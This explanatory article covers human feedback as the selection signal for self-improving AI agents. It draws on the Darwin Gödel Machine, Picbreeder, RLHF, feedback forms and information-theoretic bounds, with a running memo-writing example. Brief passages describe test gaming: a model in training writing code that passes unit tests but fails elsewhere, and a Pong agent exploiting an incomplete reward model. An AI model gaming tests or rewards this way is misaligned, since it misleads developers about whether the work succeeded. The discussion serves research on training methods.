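# Human Feedback as the Selection Signal for Self-Improving AI Agents

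## How human judgment can select among versions of an agent

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools and instructions, that carries out a task over several steps, such as searching, reading, running code and writing, and decides what to do next. Some agents help improve themselves by proposing changes to themselves or producing the outputs that developers use to train the next version. A test then determines which changes are kept. In programming and mathematics, that test can be another program. There is usually no such program for a research plan or a piece of advice, so people have to judge. Their feedback then acts as a selection signal, because later versions do more of what people rate highly, choose or leave uncorrected, and less of what they reject.

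People were selecting among the variations a program made to itself before language models existed. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as data that it could rewrite and test, but its user did much of the selecting. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), repeats Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 point that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on this user, who interpreted the results and removed by hand the rules that led nowhere.

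### The improvement loop

In each round of improvement, the system produces variants, something evaluates them, and the better ones become the starting point for the next round.

Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), both of which can change. θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Σ stands for everything around the model, often called the harness: its instructions, memory, tools, and the control code that connects them. On their account, an agent improves itself when running it yields a signal (a result, a critique, or a proposed edit) and an update rule turns that signal into a lasting change in θ or Σ. Notes that the agent makes during one task and then discards do not count. Changes to the weights cost more, take longer, and affect the model's behaviour everywhere, while changes to the harness are faster to make and easier to undo.

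Suppose a policy institute runs an agent that writes research memos. Given a question, such as whether a city should charge cars for entering its centre, the agent finds studies, weighs them and drafts four pages that end in a recommendation. The institute's editors judge the drafts. A new version of the agent might have new weights, after training on memos that the editors liked. It might instead have a new instruction to give the strongest objection before the recommendation, a stored note about an editor's complaint over stale statistics, or new code that compares every quotation with its source. Each of these changes produces a variant of the agent, and the editors can judge every variant in the same way, by reading its memos.

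Some researchers would not call this self-improvement. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, reserve the term for loops that run without continuing human annotation, because expert judgments are expensive and because human feedback may carry too little information to improve models further as they approach human ability. Both reasons have force, but human judgment remains in the system even when people leave the running loop. *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration* (2026) criticizes so-called self-evolving agents for still relying on workflows and reward signals that people designed. In the wider sense used here, an agent is self-improving if its own outputs or proposals supply the material for its next version, whoever does the judging.

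### What an automated verifier supplies

An automated verifier is a program that decides without human judgment whether a result is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual kinds: unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected values; proof checkers such as Lean, which check each step of a formal proof; database lookups for factual questions; and the final result in a game. When a question has a known answer, the reward is simply 1 if the model's final answer matches it and 0 if it does not.

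Such a program costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, and that verdict does not depend on how confident or well written the answer is. It can still pass wrong work, because unit tests cover only the inputs someone thought of. A model under training may find code that satisfies the tests and fails everywhere else.

Programming and mathematics have verifiers because people can define success before anyone attempts the task, and checking is then mechanical. Very little of a research memo can be checked this way. A program can count the words, follow the links and match the quotations, but it cannot so easily judge whether the evidence supports the recommendation, whether the memo left out the consideration that should have decided the question, or whether a councillor who has to vote on the issue will find it useful. Comparing the memo with a model answer does not help much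 either, because two excellent memos on the same question may not share a sentence. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that open-ended tasks have many valid answers, and that an answer may meet only some parts of a request. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that the quality of writing is either a matter of taste or depends on several requirements at once, which a yes-or-no match cannot separate. Advice and research plans are also hard to judge by their outcomes, which may come late or never, and nobody observes what would have happened under a different plan.

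An error in judging does more damage inside a self-improvement loop than outside one. According to *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a wrong judgment spoils both the current answer and the experience that the agent stores for later tasks.

Training a model on checkable tasks also makes it somewhat better at uncheckable ones. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. The untrained model scored 4.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation. Training with a verifier raised the score to 29.9 when the prompts were mathematics problems and to 35.1 when they were questions from many subjects. Training on chat prompts with a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences, raised it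 to 61.2. The chat-trained model also nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on a standard mathematics test (79.2 against 79.8). A language model judged the conversations in place of people, so the AlpacaEval scores measure human approval only indirectly, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 26 points. The verifiers evidently failed to reward much of what makes an open-ended answer good.

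### Why self-improvement took hold first in coding

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started from one plain coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its own code. The child then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system discards children that do not run or can no longer edit code, and adds the rest to the archive. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already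 has.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains are more interesting than the absolute scores, which are dated because the underlying models are from 2024 and early 2025. The models' weights never changed, so all of the improvement came from the harness. For instance, the agents gave themselves finer editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. When the researchers removed the archive and let each round build only on the latest version, one bad modification made later progress harder.

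The agent's improvements compounded because its task and its self-modification were the same kind of work. An agent that gets better at repairing other people's software should also get better at rewriting its own, so a single benchmark score measured both abilities.

Outside coding, an agent can get better at its task without getting better at improving itself. Learning to write better poems, for example, does not teach an agent to edit its own code (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *Hyperagents*, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, addresses this by changing how agents are improved. In the original system, a fixed procedure that people had written for coding determined what each parent agent worked on. In a hyperagent, that procedure is part of the program the agent can rewrite. The researchers tested both designs on predicting whether a machine learning conference had accepted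 or rejected a paper, a task with no objective ground truth. On papers held back for testing, the original design reached a median accuracy of 0.0 and the new one reached 0.710. Part of this gain came from learning how to answer, since the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers lacked the required format. A version of the old design that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 0.590, which was not significantly different statistically from the new design's score, and a reviewing agent from earlier work reached 0.630. The stronger result is that hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics tasks went on to produce good graders of olympiad mathematics within 50 rounds (0.630, against 0.0 from the untrained starting point), mostly because of general habits such as recording which changes had helped.

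The paper-review experiment used past human decisions, and the agent learned to agree with them. This works when the agent judges a fixed set of items. The memo agent writes new memos that no editor has judged yet, so either a person has to read each one or something has to predict what that person would think of it.

### Three jobs for human feedback

People can enter the loop at three points, and the points call for different kinds of attention.

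People can guide selection by stating the goal. An editor who asks for "memos for councillors with ten minutes to read, costs first" changes which memos will count as good before judging any of them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built tests intended to be hard for other AI agents. A lower score by Claude Opus 5, a strong outside model, meant a harder test. When the agent chose its own subject with no human direction, Opus 5 scored 98.0, which makes the test nearly useless. The score was 83.1 with one sentence of direction from a researcher, and 65.9 with a detailed specification and a hand-picked set of sources. On a second subject, the detailed version helped much less, lowering the score from 90.7 to 84.4. Each test had only ten tasks, and the undirected score comes from a single run, so the sizes of the effects are rough,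 but their direction is the same in both subjects.

People can also judge individual outputs during training, for example by choosing the better of two memos or flagging a paragraph that misrepresents its source. The system needs thousands of these judgments, so a single mistake, such as a tired editor choosing the worse memo, has little effect.

The editors can also accept or reject whole versions of the agent. For example, they might read twenty memos from the current agent and twenty from its proposed successor, on the same questions, and decide which agent the institute will run. They need to read several memos from each because a worse agent can write a good one by luck. Each decision also has much higher stakes, because all later versions descend from the accepted one. The Darwin Gödel Machine lowers these stakes by keeping older branches available in an archive.

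The work of stating a goal, measuring a test's difficulty, and judging drafts can be divided between people and models. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, researchers stated the goal, agents' scores on the test measured its difficulty, and a language model judged which drafts were sound enough to build on.

### From bred pictures to reward models

Human selection in evolutionary programs began with pictures. For *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew small branching figures, which he called biomorphs, and let a person choose which of them would have offspring. The method was later named interactive evolutionary computation. *Evolutionary Image Transition and Painting Using Random Walks* (2020) gives the usual definition, in which a person replaces the objective function, the formula that would otherwise score the candidates.

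Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, had a crowd of users select among small neural networks. Each network, invisible to the user, generated an image. Users looked at 15 images and selected the ones they liked, and the program mutated and recombined the networks behind them to make the next 15. A satisfied user could publish the result, and anyone else could continue from there. This got round the old problem that one person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations, often before anything notable has appeared (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). The paper reports that users, by building on each other's images, had published more than 7,000 of them from over 140,000 generations.

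Users of the image-breeding site Picbreeder found some of its best images without aiming for them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) tells how Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding from an image like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had slid down and now looked like the wheels of a car. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), the algorithm behind the site could not find users' best-known images, such as a skull and a butterfly, when researchers made those images its explicit target. People can therefore do more than stand in for a missing formula, because they notice value that nobody had specified. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the users with models that can read images. The human collection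 still scored higher on most of the study's measures of variety and recognisability, and the models tended to breed from the same few images repeatedly.

An agent's behaviour takes longer to judge than a picture. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a framework called TAMER for training behaviour from human feedback. A person watched a program play Tetris and gave it positive or negative signals for about 15 minutes. The program built a model of these signals and chose the moves the model predicted the trainer would like most, rather than simply repeating moves that had earned approval. The model could then predict the trainer's signals in positions the trainer had never seen.

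Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, carried this over to much larger learning systems. They speak of a policy, meaning the rule by which an agent picks its next action given what it has observed. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it so as to raise the reward that a second network predicts.
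2. The system cuts pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour, and a person says which clip is better.
3. The second network, the reward model, adjusts itself to fit all the choices that people have made so far.

The link between choices and rewards is a formula that also underlies chess ratings. If r(A) is the total predicted reward of clip A, then the probability that a person prefers A to B is

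exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If A and B have equal predicted rewards, a person is equally likely to choose either. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability that the person chooses A is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The researchers asked people for comparisons because these were more consistent than their numerical scores.

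A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. Hardly anyone could write a formula for a good backflip or steer the robot's joints through one, but anyone can recognise one. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Results on video games were mixed. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent then reached situations that the early comparisons didn't cover. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this.

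Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same scheme to language models. For the memo agent, editors would read pairs of memos on the same question and choose the better one, and a reward model would learn to predict their choices. The agent would then write thousands of memos that no editor will read, the reward model would score each one, and a training algorithm would adjust the agent's weights to make memos like the high-scoring ones more probable. The standard objective, as Yin and colleagues write it, is the average score from the reward model minus a penalty. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, commonly the model before this training. It keeps the agent's writing close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The larger β is, the less the agent changes in pursuit of a higher score.

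Comparing memos takes much longer than comparing video clips of robots. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of clips took about five hours, which would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. If an editor needs forty minutes to compare two memos properly, 5,000 comparisons would take more than 3,300 hours.

### How far the comparison with natural selection goes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compare their system with evolution, in which a mutation occurs without being verified in advance and the organism then lives or dies with it. The comparison is sound in two respects. Versions differ, and their differences affect how many descendants each version has. A trait therefore spreads to the degree that it covaries with the score, whether or not anybody meant to reward it. For example, memos will grow longer if editors tend to favour longer ones.

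The analogy with natural selection is loose in other respects. People select deliberately, and *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) likens Picbreeder's users to livestock breeders. Breeding is a better model than natural selection for human feedback in general. Breeders can plan ahead, keep a poor specimen for one promising trait, or change their goals. They can also misjudge what they select, whereas natural selection depends on whether an animal actually survives and reproduces. An editor may like a memo that is wrong about the congestion charge, and the agent version that wrote it will still be used to produce new versions. Variation is also purposeful, at least in newer systems. A parent agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine studies its failures and proposes a fix, while biological mutations arise regardless of whether they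 are useful.

Gradient training, the method behind RLHF, resembles natural selection even less, because it adjusts one set of weights rather than discarding rival models. For each memo, the algorithm computes which small change in each weight would make that memo more probable, then moves the weights in that direction if the memo scored better than expected and in the opposite direction if it scored worse. After thousands of these steps, the model may write very differently. Developers select in the stricter sense when they compare finished versions and keep one. An agent like the memo writer would usually go through both processes, first many small adjustments driven by predicted approval and then a single yes or no from the editors.

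## Choosing the form of feedback: ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations

An editor at the policy institute can give a memo on congestion charging a score, say whether it is better than another memo, rewrite its weakest paragraph, or write the whole memo afresh as an example. Each is a feedback channel, a form in which a person's judgment reaches the system. They take the editor from a few minutes to a working day, and how much an agent can learn from them varies even more.

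### What each form asks of a person

A rating places one output on a scale, such as 1 to 10 or thumbs up and down. The editor has to read only one memo, but she needs to apply the same standard all week, and her 7 should mean roughly what a colleague's 7 means. People are not very good at this kind of consistency, which is why Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons in their robot experiments.

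In a comparison, the editor picks the better of two outputs, and in a ranking, she puts a longer list in order. She no longer needs a fixed standard, because she only has to judge the outputs against each other. But her answer doesn't show how much better the preferred output is, or whether it is any good, since she may be choosing between two memos that the institute would never publish.

With a correction, the editor changes what the agent produced. The system can treat the corrected memo as better than the original, and the position of the change shows where the fault was. This assumes that she can fix what is wrong. If she had only ten minutes, she probably doesn't approve of everything she left unchanged.

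In a demonstration, the person performs the task herself. This requires that she can do the task well, and nobody could have demonstrated the previous section's robot backflip by steering the joints. People may also want an agent to act differently than they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

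### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one model for all these forms. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice that a person made from a set of options, whether or not anyone laid the options out. The model needs to know what the options were and what behaviour of the agent each option stands for, which the researchers call its grounding. If r is the unknown reward, meaning a number for how much the person wants a given behaviour, then the probability that the person picks option c is

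exp(β × r(behaviour that c stands for)) / (the sum of the same expression over all the options).

β, which is unrelated to the penalty weight β in the previous section, describes how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. With two options and β = 1, the model is the comparison formula that Christiano and colleagues used. To infer the reward from her choices, the learner starts with many candidate rewards and, after each choice, shifts probability towards those under which that choice was likely.

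For the memo agent, the options and groundings work out roughly as follows.

| Form | What the editor chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two memos | The chosen memo |
| Demonstration | Every memo she could have written | The memo she wrote |
| Correction | Every edit she could have made | The memo with her edit carried through |
| Thumbs up or down | Up, down | Up: this memo. Down: the memo she had expected |
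| Stopping the agent | Stop, let it continue | Stop: the work so far. Continue: the finished memo |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any memo that follows the instruction |

The entry for thumbs reflects earlier experiments, which found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. In a self-improvement loop, those expectations rise as the agent gets better. A memo that would have earned a thumbs up in March may earn a thumbs down in September, so a flat average rating over six months does not show that the agent has stopped improving.

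To learn from a demonstration or correction, a learner has to guess what else the person could have done, and a wrong guess misleads it. Suppose an editor writes an example memo without this year's traffic figures because she has no access to them. A learner that assumes she could have included them will conclude that she didn't want them. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the form of feedback a person picks is itself evidence. An editor who discards a draft and starts again shows by that choice alone that she has a low opinion of it.

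### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Because the model expresses every form of feedback in the same terms, a learner can calculate which form would narrow down the candidate rewards most and ask for it. Jeon and colleagues tested this with a program that had to find good routes across coloured grids of 25 by 25 cells, where the unknown reward was a weighting of three colour values. The program put ten questions to a simulated person who never made mistakes, using four grids for the questions and four more for testing. Jeon and colleagues averaged the results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations eliminated many candidates early and then nearly stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually eliminated more. A learner that could ask for either found better routes than one restricted to demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one restricted to comparisons.

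A single demonstration rules out every weighting under which another route would have been better. But many weightings share the same best route, and demonstrating that route again cannot distinguish between them. The learner can distinguish between them by asking a person to compare two routes that the remaining weightings rank differently.

Bıyık and colleagues measured how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, their learner recovered a simulated user's reward as accurately as it did with 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm. Three demonstrations were not always better than one. The robot arm is hard to steer, and the extra demonstrations were worse and made the result less accurate. Fifteen people then trained a real arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one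 demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the second method produced the better robot. After training on demonstrations alone, the arm often did not even reach for its target, because the learner had put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. The participants did not find the second method any easier, and some complained about the 45 seconds it took to generate each comparison.

The advice to start with demonstrations depends on how reliable the demonstrator is. In simulations, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022) found that demonstrations were the most informative form of feedback when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low, even though the simulated person was equally unreliable at both. An erratic person choosing among all possible routes will usually pick one that reveals little,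 while a comparison limits her to two options that the learner chose because they were informative. They also found that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it, because the learner then treats mistakes as preferences. In a study of seven people using deliberately slippery controls, estimating β from each person's own answers improved learning from demonstrations, and helped especially when the learner could choose which form of feedback to request.

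These experiments covered two or three forms each. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole class of situations) and comparisons between descriptions. The tests used ten simulated environments, including walking, robot-arm and highway-driving tasks. For each form, the researchers generated 10,000 items of feedback from the true reward or from expert agents, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a new agent on the reward model. Comparisons, the standard choice in the field, did no better than several alternatives. Both kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. In some environments, agents trained on any of the six forms did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. When the researchers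 added errors to the feedback, ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than descriptions did.

Averaging all six reward models helped little. The combination matched the best single form for one running body and did no better than the average form for a walking one. The study also gave every form the same number of items, although 10,000 demonstrations would take people far longer to produce than 10,000 ratings. Descriptions had a further advantage because each one gave the average true reward of a cluster of similar situations, which no person could supply. The results therefore show that there is no special reason to use comparisons by default, but they don't establish which form is most useful per hour of human work.

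### Bits in a judgment

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. An answer that singles out one of N equally likely possibilities carries log2 N bits, which sets a ceiling for each form:

- A comparison carries at most 1 bit, or log2 3 = 1.6 bits if "about equal" is allowed.
- Picking the best of K outputs carries at most log2 K bits, so 2 bits for the best of four.
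- A full ranking of K outputs carries at most log2 K! bits, where K! is the number of possible orders. Four memos have 24 orders, hence 4.6 bits.
- A rating from 1 to 10 carries at most log2 10 = 3.3 bits.

Written corrections and demonstrations carry far more information than ratings or comparisons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each new token (a word or piece of a word) holds about 3 bits of information that a well-trained language model could not have predicted. A 2,000-word memo is about 2,700 tokens, so as a demonstration it would hold about 8,000 bits. A rewritten 60-word paragraph would hold about 240.

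Most of those bits have nothing to do with quality. If the editor could just as well have written "the charge would raise" or "the charge is likely to bring in", the agent learns nothing about good memos from the bits that specify which phrase she used. Nobody has a reliable way to measure what fraction of the bits do relate to quality.

A learner can get more information from a comparison if people also indicate how strong their preference is. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the choice between two robot movements with a slider. In a driving simulation, the match between learned and true reward weights reached 0.86 (1 would be perfect) after 20 slider answers, against 0.77 after 20 choices with an "about equal" option. In two studies with 18 and 14 people, the learner also predicted a person's later answers better after ten slider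 answers than after ten choices. However, people found the choices slightly easier and did not clearly prefer the robot behaviour learned from the slider.

### What disagreement costs

The ceilings assume that nobody makes mistakes. To see what mistakes cost, suppose that any two editors agree on 73% of memo pairs, that each is right with the same probability p on every pair, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

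p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, which gives p ≈ 0.84.

After hearing a verdict that is right 84% of the time, a learner is still somewhat unsure which memo is better. The remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy,

h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p),

which is 0.64 bits at p = 0.84. The comparison therefore carries 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 bits, and the institute needs nearly three of them to get one full bit.

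The same rate of agreement can arise in other ways. Perhaps every editor gets the clearest 46% of pairs right and guesses on the rest. Two editors would again agree 73% of the time, but each would be right only 73% of the time instead of 84%. An average comparison then carries 0.46 bits if the learner can tell the clear pairs from the guesses, and 0.16 bits if it can't. Errors that editors share are more harmful, since a shared bias toward confident prose raises their agreement without making them more accurate. A later section covers such systematic errors.

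Ratings are noisy too. If memo quality follows a bell curve with variance V, and the editor's errors follow one with variance N, a rating carries about ½ log2 (1 + V/N) bits. An editor whose errors have half the spread of memo quality (V/N = 4) supplies about 1.2 bits per rating. She would also pick the better of two random memos about 85% of the time, about as reliably as the editor in the comparison example.

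### Bits per minute of an editor's time

Nearly all the time spent giving feedback on the memo agent's work goes to reading. Suppose reading one memo properly takes 20 minutes, rewriting a paragraph takes another 10, and writing a memo from scratch takes eight hours. These times are assumptions, like the rate of agreement, and an institute could replace them with its own.

| Feedback from one editor | Bits | Minutes | Bits per minute |
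|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two memos, right 84% of the time | 0.36 | 40 | 0.009 |
| Best of four memos, right 70% of the time | 0.64 | 80 | 0.008 |
| Ranking of four memos, without errors | 4.6 | 80 | 0.06 |
| Rating of one memo | 1.2 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Rewritten paragraph | up to 240 | 30 | up to 8 |
| Memo written from scratch | up to 8,000 | 480 | up to 17 |

An editor who has read four memos should rank them all rather than just name the best one, because ranking the other three takes little extra time. Even if editors' personal standards differ as much as the memos differ in quality, a rating carries about 0.4 bits, more than twice as much per minute as a comparison. Comparisons worked well for short video clips, but reading a second memo doubles the time required. The reason to compare memos anyway is that drifting standards can push all the ratings in one direction, as when expectations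 rise, as well as add noise.

The figures for corrections and demonstrations are upper limits that no one will reach, but they are far higher than the figures for comparisons. In the eight hours it takes to write a memo, an editor could make 12 comparisons, worth 4.3 bits in total. Writing the memo is a better use of her day if at least 5 of its 8,000 bits concern quality and are new to the agent. That is very likely for the first demonstration, much less likely for the hundredth, and no longer true once the agent writes better memos than she does. This fits the experiments in which demonstrations helped most at the start.

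### One bit at the end of a long task

The same kind of counting has led to a dispute about reinforcement learning in general. An agent often works through a long episode (one complete attempt at a task) and receives a single reward at the end. In gradient training, that reward determines only whether the attempt becomes more or less probable, and by how much. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit, regardless of the episode's length, which researchers write as O(1) bits per episode. The average is lower when the result is predictable. An agent that passes 1% or 99% of the time gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt.

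Ordinary training text, by contrast, provides a training signal at every token. The Oxford Martin page compares the 3 bits per token from this text with less than 0.0001 bits per token from reasoning tasks with episodes of over 10,000 tokens, and possibly less than one bit per million tokens from long software tasks. Its headline estimate is that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

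Yet reinforcement learning works very well on language models, often within a few hundred training steps. One reason is that a verdict on a memo, though it carries few bits, is entirely about whether the memo succeeded, whereas predicting every word of a successful memo teaches the agent a great deal about the wording and only incidentally what made the memo succeed. A trained language model also needs few bits to change its behaviour usefully. It can already write memos in countless styles, and if the editors' standard is one of 1,000 possible standards, ten bits are enough to identify it. The robot backflip took 900 comparisons, so people supplied at most 900 bits, about as much information as 300 tokens of text.

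The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes part of this reply, noting on its page that much internet text is of little value and that success or failure is nearly always relevant. It suggests that, given the shortage of bits, agents will become very good at the tasks they trained on but pick up fewer unrelated skills.

Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. The number of bits limits how much a person can specify, but a short specification can still make a large difference to performance. It cannot produce behaviour that the agent never shows. Suppose the memo agent looks for contrary evidence in one draft out of five. Approving those drafts will make the habit more common. If it never looks for contrary evidence, there are no such drafts to approve, and an editor would do better to insert the missing paragraph herself or write an example memo. A later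 section covers training methods that can use her written comments directly.

### The Alignment Bottleneck

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses the count of bits to derive a lower bound on an agent's error. It treats the person as a communication channel with two stages. The first stage runs from U, what the person really wants, to H, the judgment she forms. The second runs from H to Y, the feedback she gives. Both take place within a context S that the agent can also see, such as the question the memo has to answer. The first stage can lose information because people have limited time and attention, and the second can lose more because a person may have only two buttons to press. The channel's capacity C is the smaller of the two stages' capacities.

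Suppose there are M possible goals, all equally likely. Each goal has one suitable action, whose loss (a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the result is) is at most ε. Any action that does not suit the true goal has a loss of at least ε + Δ. The agent sees one piece of feedback and then acts. The bound follows in four steps.

1. The agent's action amounts to a guess at the goal. A wrong guess costs at least ε + Δ, so the expected loss is at least (ε + Δ) × P, where P is the probability of guessing wrong.
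2. Before the feedback, the agent's uncertainty about the goal is log2 M bits. If the feedback carries I bits about the goal, log2 M − I bits of uncertainty remain on average.
3. That remainder cannot be large if the agent usually guesses right. Settling whether the guess is right takes at most 1 bit, and only when it is wrong, with probability P, does the agent also need up to log2 M bits to find the true goal. So log2 M − I ≤ 1 + P × log2 M, which rearranges to P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log2 M. This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.
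4. No later stage can restore what an earlier one lost, so I is at most C.

Putting these together gives

expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log2 M),

or zero where the right-hand side is negative.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible standards for a good memo, so that log2 M = 10, and the loss is 0 for the right standard and 1 for any wrong one. A single comparison with C = 0.36 gives an expected loss of at least 1 − 1.36/10 = 0.86. This bound is loose, because one verdict with two possible values cannot raise the chance of a correct guess above about 0.2%. The bound is more informative for richer feedback. To reduce the loss to 0.1, the channel has to carry at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits, which a few written sentences might do but no button can.

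Cao expects the first stage, the person's own thinking, to be the usual bottleneck. For comparisons, the bottleneck is the second stage, conveying the judgment, because even an editor who understands her standard in great detail can convey at most 1 bit per comparison. A correction lets her convey more, but it doesn't improve her thinking, except perhaps by making her think harder about a paragraph as she rewrites it.

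### When the same goal lasts

The bound does not contain the size of the training set, so Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot lower the loss below the bound while C and M stay fixed. This conclusion depends on each piece of feedback coming with its own goal, drawn afresh. The agent can learn from earlier comparisons how people tend to express themselves, but nothing about its current goal.

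An institute's standard for memos does not change with every memo. If n comparisons all concern the same goal, and each editor's error is independent of the others, the information adds up. The n verdicts together carry at most n × C bits about the goal, so the bound becomes

expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (n × C + 1) / log2 M).

With 1,024 standards and 0.36 bits per comparison, the bound falls to zero at n = 25, or about 17 hours of editing. At that point the bound no longer rules out success, but does not guarantee it. A crude scheme that usually succeeds is to find ten pairs of memos such that each answer halves the remaining standards, show each pair to nine editors, and take the majority answer. If each editor is right 84% of the time, the majority is wrong on a given pair about 0.8% of the time, and all ten answers are correct about 93% of the time. This takes 90 comparisons, or 60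 hours. The hard part in practice would be finding such pairs.

More labels therefore help with lasting goals, and the original bound applies to goals that come up once. If a councillor asks for a single memo and gives it a thumbs down, her rating gives the agent at most one bit of information about what she wanted. Other people's past ratings help only to the extent that she wants what they wanted.

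The limit can persist however many judgments are collected. The sum n × C assumes that every verdict draws afresh on the true goal. If the editors instead answer every comparison from a fixed, shared idea of a good memo, more verdicts reveal that idea more exactly, but they cannot carry more information about the true goal than the idea itself contains. If it captures 6 of the 10 bits, the expected loss stays at or above 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, whether there are 25 comparisons or 25,000. Similarly, if none of the editors can tell a sound statistical argument from a faulty one, any number of comparisons carries zero bits about that distinction.

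## Getting more from few human judgments

The 90 comparisons in the previous section were usually enough to find the editors' standard because each pair of memos split the remaining possibilities in half. With random pairs, the institute would often use 40 minutes of an editor's time to get an answer it could have predicted. Choosing better questions is the easiest way to save that time, so a builder would try it first. After that, the institute can reuse the comments editors already write, and then have a model do most of the judging while people check and correct it.

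### Asking where an answer teaches most

Active learning lets a model choose which examples people label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists the standard strategies. Uncertainty sampling picks the example for which the model's prediction is least certain, and query by committee picks the one for which several models' predictions differ most. Other methods estimate how much a label would change the model or reduce its later errors.

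A learner can also calculate what a question is worth before asking it. Suppose it has several candidate standards that the editor might hold. For each one, it works out the probability that she would choose the left-hand memo. The expected information gain is then

h(average of these probabilities) − average of h(each probability),

where h is the binary entropy from the previous section. The first term measures how unsure the learner is of her answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew her standard, which is noise that no learner can use.

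In this example, the editor is equally likely to care most about costs, evidence, brevity or a clear recommendation, and 84% of the time she picks the memo that best meets her standard.

| Pair of memos | Average chance that she picks the left one | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All four standards favour the left memo | 84% | 0 |
| Three favour the left, one the right | 67% | 0.28 |
| Two favour the left, two the right | 50% | 0.37 |
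| The memos tie under every standard | 50% | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling would rate a pair of memos that splits the standards evenly the same as a pair that ties under every standard, because the predicted chance of her picking either memo is 50% in both cases. But if the memos tie under every standard, her answer is random and gives no information about the standards. If the standards split evenly and she picks the left memo, the probability of each of the two standards that favour it rises from 25% to 42%, and that of each of the others falls to 8%. The next pair should then be one on which the two more probable standards disagree.

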